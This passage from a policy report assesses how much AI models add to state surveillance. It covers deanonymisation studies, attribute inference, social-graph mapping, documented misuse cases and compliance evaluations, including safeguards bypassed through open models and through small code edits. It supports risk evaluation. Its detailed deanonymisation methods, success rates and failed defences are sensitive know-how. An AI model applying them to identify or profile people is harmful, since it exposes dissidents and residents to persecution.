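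Asking the witness more questions can narrow the search. *FitPro* (2025) describes a system that uses general models' ability to match text with images. On the CUHK-PEDES dataset, its top match was the right person 78.4% of the time from a single description, and more than 90% of the time after several rounds of questions.

No published test appears to directly compare a leading general model with a specialised system at finding a person from a description. The closest results use the RSTPReid dataset. In *MMReID-Bench*, GPT-4.1 picked the person matching a description from four images 82.2% of the time. *ROGLE* scored 65.2%, but it searched a much larger set of images.

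Kim and colleagues tested a more realistic investigation, in which a language-model agent questions a simulated witness and uses camera locations and travel times to narrow down a pool of 1,273 people. The best agent scored 0.383 out of 1 on tasks about where the witness saw the person and 0.590 on tasks about when. The score rises with correct answers and falls with unnecessary questions. Removing the agent's specialised tools cut its accuracy by as much as 49.6 percentage points. The agent worked from a database of labelled attributes, such as clothing colour, so it avoided the mistakes that software would make when extracting them from video.

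*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) similarly uses language-model agents to turn a free-form request into a structured search, and conventional vision software to examine the footage. The agents handle only text, so any sufficiently capable language model can do this. An officer could run a complicated search without learning the software or asking a technician, though the matching would be no more accurate than before.

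### Who would gain from a general model

An opponent of a surveillance threshold could argue that general models add little here because governments can already buy better tracking software. For a well-equipped city, the evidence on accuracy and speed mostly supports this. Li and Gong's general model took 67.8 milliseconds to compare two images on one graphics card. At that speed, comparing one wanted person with all 50 million sightings would take 39 days, but checking the 500 false candidates from a specialised system would take 34 seconds. Such a city would therefore use specialised software for most of the matching, and a general model to check the results and run searches in plain language.

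The argument is weaker for small operators, because they can tolerate much higher error rates. Suppose a shop records 5,000 sightings a day and wants to know when one banned customer returns. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it would get a false alarm every other day. In Sony and colleagues' tests on web photos, BLIP2 found 50% of true matches at that rate. That is poor by the standards of face recognition, but it could be enough for a shop whose customers pass several cameras.

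The shop could do better with AdaFace, which is free to download and found 99.3% of true matches on the same test. But someone would have to install it, connect it to the cameras, crop the faces correctly and choose the match score that triggers an alarm. On another dataset, AdaFace's success rate fell from 99% to 77% when the crops included too much background. A shop may not have the engineers or vendor that a large police force has to do this work.

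A general model could save the shop much of that work by comparing the images itself or helping an employee set up the specialised software. None of these studies measured how much time or money this would save, so the size of the uplift for small operators is unknown. Set-up is also getting easier without general models. Wang and colleagues used a specialised model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions to work out the positions of the cameras in two real warehouses automatically from the video.

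## Judging uplift in text and records: linking accounts and mapping relationships

Cameras show where people go, but to learn what they believe or whom they trust, the example city would need text and records, such as social media posts, messages, purchases and phone locations. Suppose an anonymous account keeps criticising the mayor. An analyst might work out from its posts that the owner is a nurse in her forties who lives near the harbour, which is called attribute inference. Putting a name to the account is called deanonymisation. The analyst could also find out which residents she talks to, and whom they talk to in turn, to build a social graph, a map with people as points and relationships as links.

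Language models have clearly made attribute inference and deanonymisation cheaper. There is much less evidence that they have done the same for mapping social graphs, and none of it seems to involve a frontier model.

### Guessing attributes from writing

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to guess eight attributes of Reddit users, including age, income and location, from 5,814 comments on 520 public profiles. The researchers first spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, using a search engine and the names of the forums, while the models saw only the comments.

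GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time with its first guess. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with 86.2% accuracy on location. In an illustrative example, GPT-4 infers that someone who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn" lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about a 240th of the time.

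The accuracy figure is probably too high for the average person online. The researchers took the comments from forums they chose because people were likely to reveal such details there. The labels were also human judgements, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, who could be wrong.

A repressive government would probably want to know people's politics more than any other attribute. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats from the site Debate.org and on 1,992 Reddit users whose comments were popular in one party's forum. Guessing would earn an F1 score of about 0.5 on this task. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, compared with 0.612 and 0.579 for the best conventional classifiers, so the uplift was small.

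GPT-4o was much better at inferring users' politics when the researchers combined its guesses about each user and kept only the most confident ones. On Reddit posts about subjects other than politics, its score rose from 0.606 to 0.799. It also needed no training examples, whereas a conventional classifier has to learn from people whose politics the operator already knows. That could matter to a government looking for a new kind of opponent, for whom no training set exists.

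Even a score of 0.8 would produce a poor list of suspects. Suppose supporters of a banned party make up 2% of the city's million residents, and a model classifies 80% of supporters and 80% of everyone else correctly. It would find 16,000 of the 20,000 supporters but also flag 196,000 other people, so only about one in thirteen of the people flagged would be a supporter. The city couldn't sensibly use the list to arrest people, but it could use it to decide whose job applications to reject.

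### Matching records before language models

Researchers could match anonymous records to named people long before language models existed, as long as the data was structured. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. They looked for pairs of accounts that had rated the same films similarly at about the same time, and gave more weight to matches on obscure films.

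A year later, Narayanan and Shmatikov re-identified people without ratings, using only the pattern of who was connected to whom. The method in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) starts with a few people whom the attacker can recognise in both a named network and an anonymous one, then works outwards by looking for others with matching links to them. For networks of 100,000 to a million members, 30 to 150 starting people were enough. The method re-identified a third of the users known to have accounts on both Twitter and Flickr, with an error rate of 12%. The strongest attacker in the paper's threat model is a government agency interested in "global surveillance". *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) adds that such an agency might want to link separate networks, such as email and telephone contacts.

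These methods belong in the baseline, and they are hard to beat on tidy data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix task with 1,000 anonymous users to choose from. The agents had plain-language instructions and could write code, but had no method tuned for them. When the attacker knew eight of the target's ratings, with some errors in the scores and dates, the old method found the right user 98.3% of the time and GPT-5 found them 99.0% of the time. With only two ratings, the old method managed 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates, while GPT-5 reached 79.2% and Claude 4.5 got 53.3%. The agents added almost nothing to accuracy when the records overlapped a lot, but one of the two added a good deal when they barely overlapped.

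### Linking accounts from ordinary text

Most of what people write online is free text. One account might mention a long drive to a hospital job, a daughter's fencing competitions and a dislike of a particular programming language, while a professional profile lists employers and degrees. Before a conventional program can compare the two, someone has to decide which details matter and find a way to extract them from each site. A language model can summarise both in comparable terms and then weigh the possible matches. It can recognise that the fencing narrows the field more than the hospital job does, and that conflicting dates may rule someone out. A skilled investigator can do this too, but only for a few people at a time.

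Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured the difference this makes. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. After removing names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, they tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. They compared three methods: an adaptation of the Netflix method using 332 professional attributes, a numerical comparison of summaries written by a language model, and the same comparison followed by a model that reasoned about the best candidates.

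| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Comparing summaries, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Precision here is the share of claimed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the 987 people whom the method correctly links. The 45.1% may be too high, because a separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the full set of accounts at 99% precision. Both figures are hundreds of times the baseline's.

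However, the baseline was weak because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for film ratings. A well-funded agency might have trained a better matching program for careers and forum posts. Lermen and colleagues did not test such a program, so their results show how much language models add for someone without one.

Accounts are also much easier to link when people discuss the same things on both. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialist ones, then tried to match the halves using film opinions. At 90% precision, they could link only 8.5% of users overall. They could link 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

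They also let an agent search the open web for the owners of 338 Hacker News accounts, again with direct identifiers removed. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per account. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. At four hours per account, investigating 100,000 accounts would take the example city's analysts 400,000 hours, more than all 200 of them work in a year. The agent would cost $100,000 to $400,000.

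### Large pools and missing matches

The city shouldn't expect to identify 67% of its 100,000 accounts, though. Everyone in these tests had published a link between their account and their name, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall figures, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real attacks. Even if it does, precision depends on how many candidates there are and how many of the accounts have a match among them.

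A larger pool contains more people who happen to resemble the target. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of accepting the right person and a one-in-a-million chance of accepting any given wrong one. With 10,000 candidates, it would accept an average of 0.01 wrong people per search, and 98% of its claimed links would be correct. With a million candidates, it would accept an average of one wrong person per search, and the share of correct links would fall to 33%.

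The operator can restore precision by requiring stronger evidence, but will then find fewer people. The last column of the table shows the recall of Lermen and colleagues' best method in the LinkedIn test at 90% precision.

| Candidates | Precision with a fixed standard of evidence (illustration) | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 55.2% (measured with 89,000) |
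| 1,000,000 | 33% | 45.1% (extrapolated) |
| 100,000,000 | 0.5% | 27.4% (extrapolated) |

The decline is surprisingly gentle, but the bottom two rows assume that a trend measured on up to 89,000 candidates continues far beyond them.

Many accounts also have no match at all. Their owners may live elsewhere, have no public profile, or not be people. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in slightly different notation is:

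precision = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of accounts with a true match. For an account that has one, c is the chance that the system links it to the right person and w the chance that it picks the wrong person. For an account without a match, f is the chance that the system names someone anyway. If c is 45% and both w and f are 5%, a search on 100,000 accounts gives:

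| Accounts with a true match | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 50% | 22,500 | 5,000 | 82% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 5,000 | 47% |
| 1% | 450 | 5,000 | 8% |

The system is equally good in every row. An evaluation in which every account has a match would produce a figure of 90%, but the city might get 8%.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the attacker's chances. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate is little more than a guess, because they tested the method on only 5,000 accounts without a match. To reach 90% precision, it could name someone for only about one in every million such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on the 5,000, its error rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

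Even at 90% precision, 100,000 claimed links would include 10,000 that point to the wrong person. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each link, the job would take the city's 200 analysts about 31 eight-hour days each. A government could skip the checking if it were willing to question those 10,000 wrong people.

### Later tests and defences

The best follow-up is *AgentDoxx*, by Wen and Li (2026). They generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and asked 15 configurations of language models to name the interviewees. The five best configurations were right about 47% to 48% of the time, and two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

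Most of the names the models proposed were wrong, but the models' confidence was a fairly good guide to which were right. For six configurations, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An operator could therefore discard most of the bad links without paying anyone to check them. Without web search, three open-weight models could still name 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training.

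Everyone in the test had a public profile. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released with identifying details removed, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). They used a smaller model for that search and had no list of true identities, so the real share could be higher, but the result is still a reason not to generalize from the 48%.

Wen and Li then tried six defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews, each of which at least one configuration had already identified. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 configurations.

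| Defence | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Paraphrasing the phrases most likely to identify someone | 48.4% |
| Removing those phrases | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify people | 21.6% |

Masking is the standard way to anonymise text, but at least one configuration could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees after masking. Adding false details worked better, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

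The instruction not to identify people had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, went from naming 95.1% of the interviewees to naming none, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but in 62% of cases its searches had already turned up the right name. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

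Developers would also struggle to spot deanonymisation by looking at individual requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking it because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Ko and colleagues found that agents can deanonymise people even when the request doesn't mention identity. When they asked Claude 4.5 for a harmless analysis of two sets of records, it linked the anonymous person to the right name in 16 of 20 test cases. A privacy instruction suppressed this but made the agent worse at its assigned task.

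Wen and Li recommend making re-identification "an explicit target in pre-release safety evaluation", which is close to what a surveillance threshold would require. Their tests suggest developers could measure progress this way. On the 143 interviews without defences, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1%. Part of that gap is due to size, since GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it came out.

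### Data that agencies can buy

A government may not need to infer who owns an account if it can buy records that identify them. In the crackdown that Ball imagines, federal agencies have bought records that let them unmask someone who connected a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or used X just once to log in to a delivery service. The scenario is weak evidence of how often agencies do this. But where such a record exists, a simple database search can identify the account's owner, and a language model adds very little.

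Location data is also for sale. The company Cuebiq collects it from nearly 70 million mobile devices, covering roughly 20% of the United States, according to *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026). At the same coverage, a dataset for the example city would include about 200,000 residents. Cuebiq anonymises its data, but that offers limited protection. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in space and time were enough to identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. An agency that already knows where someone lives and works may need only an ordinary program to find that person's phone in the data.

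Bought data therefore reduces the uplift for agencies that can afford it, at least for the people it covers. Language models are more useful for filling the gaps in that data. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that profiles people from public web pages, starting with little more than a name and an employer or university. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and more than 90% of the reported facts were accurate. Profiling all the city's residents at that price would cost up to $3 million. However, a profile of 50 facts could contain four or five mistakes. Many residents will also have far less about them online than the people the agent was built to find, whose names an attacker might get from sites such as Google Scholar.

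### Mapping relationships

A state that can obtain phone records already has a social graph, because the records list who called whom. Without them, it has to infer relationships from other evidence. One of the oldest methods is to look at the contacts two people share. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) used networks of scientific co-authors to show that existing links alone can help predict future ones.

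Among five residents, Ana knows Ben and Carla, Dev also knows Ben and Carla, and Carla knows Eve. That leaves five pairs with no known link. The simplest method counts the contacts each pair shares. Adamic–Adar refines this by giving less weight to a shared contact who knows many people, because knowing the same postman is weaker evidence of a link than knowing the same recluse. Each shared contact adds 1 ÷ ln(number of people they know), where ln is the natural logarithm. Carla knows three people, so she adds 0.91, while Ana, Ben and Dev know two each and add 1.44 each.

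| Pair | Shared contacts | Adamic–Adar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla | Ana, Dev | 2.89 |
| Ana and Dev | Ben, Carla | 2.35 |
| Ana and Eve | Carla | 0.91 |
| Dev and Eve | Carla | 0.91 |
| Ben and Eve | none | 0 |

An analyst would investigate Ben and Carla first. If Ben and Eve were secretly working together, this method would miss it.

*Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (Huang and Kim, 2026), a study of AI researchers, found that about 80% of new collaborations were between people with no shared co-author, so that blind spot is large. Huang and Kim tested whether Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, could predict collaborations from researchers' profiles, which included their institutions and research topics. They again used AUC, here measuring how well the model ranked real pairs above false ones. On pairs that did share a co-author, Adamic–Adar scored between 75%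 and 83% in three periods, and the model scored between 71% and 79% on samples of such pairs.

The model also raised far too many false alarms. In the earliest period, it found 43 of the 47 real collaborations in a sample of 5,000 pairs, but its false positive rate ranged from 60% to 90%. Even at 60%, it would have wrongly flagged about 3,000 pairs. A language model should be most useful for pairs of researchers with no shared co-author, but the test of those pairs in the same period contained only one real collaboration, so its results are weak evidence. The model's AUC on that test was 65%, compared with 88% for multiplying the two researchers' citation counts.

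Specialised models do better with other kinds of evidence. *TraXion* (2026) describes a model that uses the places people visit, and when they visit them, to predict who is connected on a social platform. In Austin, its top ten guesses included a real contact 12 percentage points more often than those of the best earlier method. The model was trained on movement data and is not a general language model.

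Investigators can also extract relationships from documents. In *FineREX*, Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi (2026) trained a language model on 512 passages from court records about human smuggling. It beat a larger general-purpose model by 31 points on a 100-point scale for identifying relationships. On long documents, it also cut the share of duplicate entries from 17.8% to 11.2%. A man who appears as two people in a social graph will seem to have fewer contacts than he does. *Relation Extraction Across Entire Books to Reconstruct Community Networks* (2025) raises the related problem that a good score for extracting individual relationships may not mean that the graph identifies the right key people. For example, one missed link can hide the only person who connects two groups.

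None of these studies tests a frontier model on a city's social graph, and nobody appears to have published such a test. A frontier model might do much better than Qwen2.5-72B, but the deanonymisation results don't establish that, because recognising one person in two places is a different task from recognising that two people know each other.

For a state with phone records, a language model may be more useful for explaining links between people than for finding them. The records show that two people speak every night, but not whether they are lovers, business partners or strike organisers. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's mental health, a model reads private conversations and classifies the other person as a likely friend, partner, relative, classmate or acquaintance. It also notes who talks more and who comforts whom. The Stasi needed informers, or staff to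 steam open letters, to learn this.

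## Judging uplift from agents: building and running the whole system

Suppose the example city owns good software for spotting fights, following people between cameras and linking accounts to names. It still needs engineers to connect these programs to one another and to the city's records, and analysts to handle the output. An agent could take over some of this work, and it could add a great deal to the city's ability to watch people even if it recognised faces no better than the city's existing software.

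| Job | Example in the city | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software that joins the stages | Matching camera logs to address records | Documented in real operations |
| Reading alerts | Deciding which of 10,000 daily alerts to dismiss | Documented for social media posts, but not for camera alerts |
| Opening files on people | Gathering one resident's records and posts into a dossier | Documented in real operations |
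| Drafting recommendations | Proposing whom to question | Documented in China |
| Running everything with almost no staff | Watching, investigating and ordering action | Projected |

The documented cases come from AI companies' investigations of their own users, and some of the details are only what those users claimed.

Reading alerts could matter most to the city, whose analysts can check only about 3,500 of its 10,000 daily alerts. If an agent could reliably dismiss 65% of the alerts, the analysts could check all the rest. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an agent can do this.

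Running the whole system is harder because mistakes accumulate. If an agent handled all six stages of monitoring and got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get about 74% of cases right. A democratic city could hardly accept that error rate, but a government willing to act against the wrong person in a quarter of cases might.

### Building the system

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes an early case, in which the company banned a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users were working on a social media monitoring tool. Their sales pitches described a program that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches, debug code and translate screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights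 protests. OpenAI saw no sign that its own models did the monitoring. The code mostly referred to a small open-weight model for that task, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool.

These users could probably have managed without ChatGPT. They already had a free model for the analysis, and a competent programmer or another chatbot could have done the debugging and translation. They presumably saved some time, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

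OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two later cases in which ChatGPT contributed even less. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people it classed as Uyghur-related. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and the second didn't ask for help building the system. Chinese police were already running similar checks on petitioners' tickets by 2015, so the second user seems to have needed more help with writing the proposal than with the technology.

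In a case from June 2026, users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically copy "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out warnings. The accounts used terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that the model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. This advice was no more useful than a database textbook.

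Anthropic's cases from September 2026 are more serious because Claude helped build systems that governments then used. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a system that takes data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Iranian actors used Claude to build and release a malicious browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. Another customer was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, but Anthropic detected the project and banned the account before the platform was operational.

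A state with phone records but few engineers gets stuck at linking its data, and Claude seems to have let one person do that work for Mali. Mali might instead have hired more engineers or bought a system from a foreign vendor, as many governments have. This is the best available evidence of uplift from an agent, but it is a single case, and nobody has estimated what the alternatives would have cost.

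The Mali case also shows why banning an account may not be enough. Anthropic cut off every account it tied to these operations, but the government ran its platform on its own computers with other models. Software keeps working after its author loses access to the model that helped write it. This is an argument for testing models before release, because a developer that waits for signs of misuse may find them only after the customer has the software it wanted. In the Gulf case, however, Anthropic's monitoring worked in time.

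### Running the system

Other users wanted help with the daily work of surveillance. Axios reports that Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were, and then pick possible targets for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Officials also used it to write daily intelligence reports and query government surveillance databases. One state security bureau had its own manual on using AI for surveillance.

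Anthropic reported that Chinese intelligence work on religious affairs had gone from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

The size of that uplift depends on what an investigation involves. If the office completes 3,000 a month and each one used to take an analyst an eight-hour day, the same output would have required 180 analysts on the example city's working hours, nearly its entire staff. If each took two hours, 45 analysts would have been enough. Axios doesn't report the time per case or how many investigations got their facts right. Before it used AI, the office evidently managed with more people.

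In OpenAI's largest case, by contrast, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns against the government's critics. According to the reports, as described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), teams were using AI for monitoring and profiling, mainly open-weight models on their own computers. The reports mentioned the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the object detector YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. The same user claimed that 300 people in one province were working on influence operations, so AI had evidently not replaced the staff there.

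These operators did not need ChatGPT. When the user asked it to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

Some users wanted research on particular people or groups. In OpenAI's October 2025 cases, one user asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question, so it added little beyond an ordinary web search. Newer models were much better at identifying people from scattered clues in the tests on anonymised interviews. They might do better on such requests.

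Google has found similar uses of its Gemini models. The Chinese-linked hacking group TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about individuals, including people in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations in several countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google did not see the group attack anyone as a direct result, but the group's targets soon afterwards included similar ones in Pakistan. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the general benefit to hackers as higher productivity, including in reconnaissance. An established espionage group could have compiled the same files by hand, but more slowly.

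Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Lack of staff is one of the main limits on watching a whole population, so lower costs could turn a programme that follows known dissidents into one that investigates everyone who posts about religion. Defenders of the current frameworks could still take Klein's view as evidence that no new threat has appeared, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which covers an actor that does the same thing as before to far more people.

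Anthropic's surveillance cases all involved its cheaper Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, rather than its most powerful ones, Fable and Mythos. A threshold that only the next generation of models could reach would therefore have missed all of these cases. Klein also said that some actors had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans blocked them, so stricter rules at one company might only have made them switch sooner.

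The cases can't show how common any of this is, because a company sees only what happens on its own platform and publishes only some of what it catches. A government that used open-weight models from the start would not appear in any of these reports.

### Stealing the data first

An actor that lacks cameras or records can sometimes gain access to them through a cyberattack. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations, mainly against Ukrainian and other European governments and drone manufacturers. The group found flaws in camera-streaming services that gave it access to people's live video. It also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

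Another part of the operation was closer to mass surveillance. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests' internet traffic, along with codes identifying their devices, to its own servers. It combined this data with stolen guest lists to pick out people connected to Ukraine. Most guests were presumably of no interest, but the group had to collect data on all of them to find the few who were.

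Claude helped the group with nearly every step, from finding weak points to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group could probably have done much of this without AI, since Anthropic's findings match public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian state hacking team. Weaker attackers may gain more. Anthropic found that a lone activist and several criminals had kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one criminal case, the attackers reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They wanted money, but an extremist network with no records of its own could use the same access to track its critics.

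Existing frameworks cover part of this threat because they have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have strong safeguards against it. But those safeguards are aimed at the break-in, and matching the stolen records to names and addresses afterward is ordinary data work that a cyber threshold doesn't restrict.

### Willingness to help

Several researchers have tested whether models agree to help with surveillance. They measure compliance, the share of requests that get a useful answer. Compliance differs from uplift because a model can comply with a request and give the user nothing beyond what a search engine would have found.

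In the most detailed of these studies, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) put 55 plainly worded requests to ChatGPT through its public website. Each request asked for either a single paragraph or code, and they read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 (60%). For example, it outlined the hardware and software for matching faces from 500 cameras at once, and explained how to hide microphones throughout a block of flats.

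| Type of request | Requests | Share with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 4 | 100% |
| Planning infrastructure, such as camera networks | 7 | 85.7% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 36.4% |
| Autonomous workflows | 7 | 28.6% |

The remaining requests concerned targeting individuals, writing surveillance code and inferring private details. Without the 11 disinformation requests, which aren't about surveillance, the overall rate would be 66%. ChatGPT may have been more willing to help with infrastructure because a camera network sounds more like ordinary engineering than an automated system for monitoring journalists does. But with only seven requests in each group, a gap as large as six out of seven against two out of seven would occur by chance about one time in ten even if ChatGPT were equally willing to help with infrastructure and autonomous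 workflows.

The study ran each request once, on one product, between March and May 2026. OpenAI's website did not show which version of the model answered. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT might produce, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance in general. A one-paragraph answer is also much less than a working system.

Most importantly for uplift, they did not compare ChatGPT with a search engine or any other tool. They accept that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, and that a skilled surveillance engineer is unlikely to need ChatGPT. They argue that ChatGPT could still help by combining scattered information, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions, especially for a state with little technical capacity. The case of the consultant in Mali fits that description, but the study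 doesn't test the argument.

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested more models with 585 requests in seven areas, including propaganda, war crimes and surveillance. On the 98 surveillance requests, an automated grader judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had given harmful help 6% of the time and GPT-4o 16%. For two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 36%. All these models are now old, but the ranking still matters because the small models complied most, even though they would be much less useful than Claude to someone building a complicated system.

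The same grader gave ChatGPT 57% on Hussain and Vincent's plain requests, far above GPT-4o's 16%. Both the models and the requests differ. Pandey and colleagues left out anything that could plausibly be innocent, so that nearly every helpful answer would count as harmful. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it excludes most of what a surveillance engineer would ask. For example, an engineer asking how to merge two databases would have no reason to mention dissidents.

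In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios of surveillance and other abuses of power, such as disinformation and rigged courts. The requests came at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, where the harmful purpose was explicit, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for small changes to existing programs whose code made their authoritarian purpose fairly obvious, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 declined to improve a program for identifying political dissidents.

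Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgements. Still, the gap between the two levels is too wide to be mainly a scoring error. It suggests that refusals offer little protection when an engineer already has the code and wants help with the next piece, which is the situation that matters most for building a system.

Refusals can remove only the uplift a frontier model provides over the next best tool, and no compliance test measures that uplift. Suppose joining the example city's camera logs, number-plate records and address register would take one engineer 60 months with manuals and a search engine, 20 months with a free open-weight model, and 10 months with a new frontier model. The frontier model provides a sixfold uplift over the manuals and search engine but only a twofold uplift over the open-weight model. If it refused half the work,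 the engineer could do that half with the open-weight model, and the project would take 15 months. If it refused everything, the project would take 20 months.

Compliance scores can improve while potential uplift grows. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses the Dictatorship Eval both to train and to evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better on it than earlier versions. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret so developers can't train on them before the test. But a secret version of the test would still measure only how often a model refuses. A new model could refuse more of Hall's requests and also be much better at joining databases for anyone whose request it didn't recognise as harmful.

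## How to measure surveillance uplift

To measure how much a model helps with surveillance, a developer would have to compare people doing the same surveillance task with and without the model. No company appears to have published such a comparison, but researchers have run several in biology. Many of the problems they met would recur in a surveillance trial.

The developer would need to choose an actor, a task, a baseline and an outcome to measure. It would also need to decide how to scale the result up to a whole population and what result should cause concern. It should make all these choices before seeing any results from the trial, so that nobody can adjust them to get the answer they want.

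### The actor and the task

Biological trials mostly recruit novices, because their threat model is a novice with a dangerous goal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that tested whether an unreleased model helped 527 non-experts plan attacks. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of training for most weapon types. In the chemical part, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have a degree in it. The researchers excluded complete beginners, who could not have acted on the model's advice, and experts, who could already plan an attack without it.

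The example city has 200 trained analysts, so a trial for it should recruit people with similar skills, such as former police analysts or private investigators. They will be harder to find than students. Measuring uplift for an extremist group with five members and no specialised software would require a separate trial, with different participants and a different baseline. The two results should not be averaged, because the average would not show the uplift for either actor.

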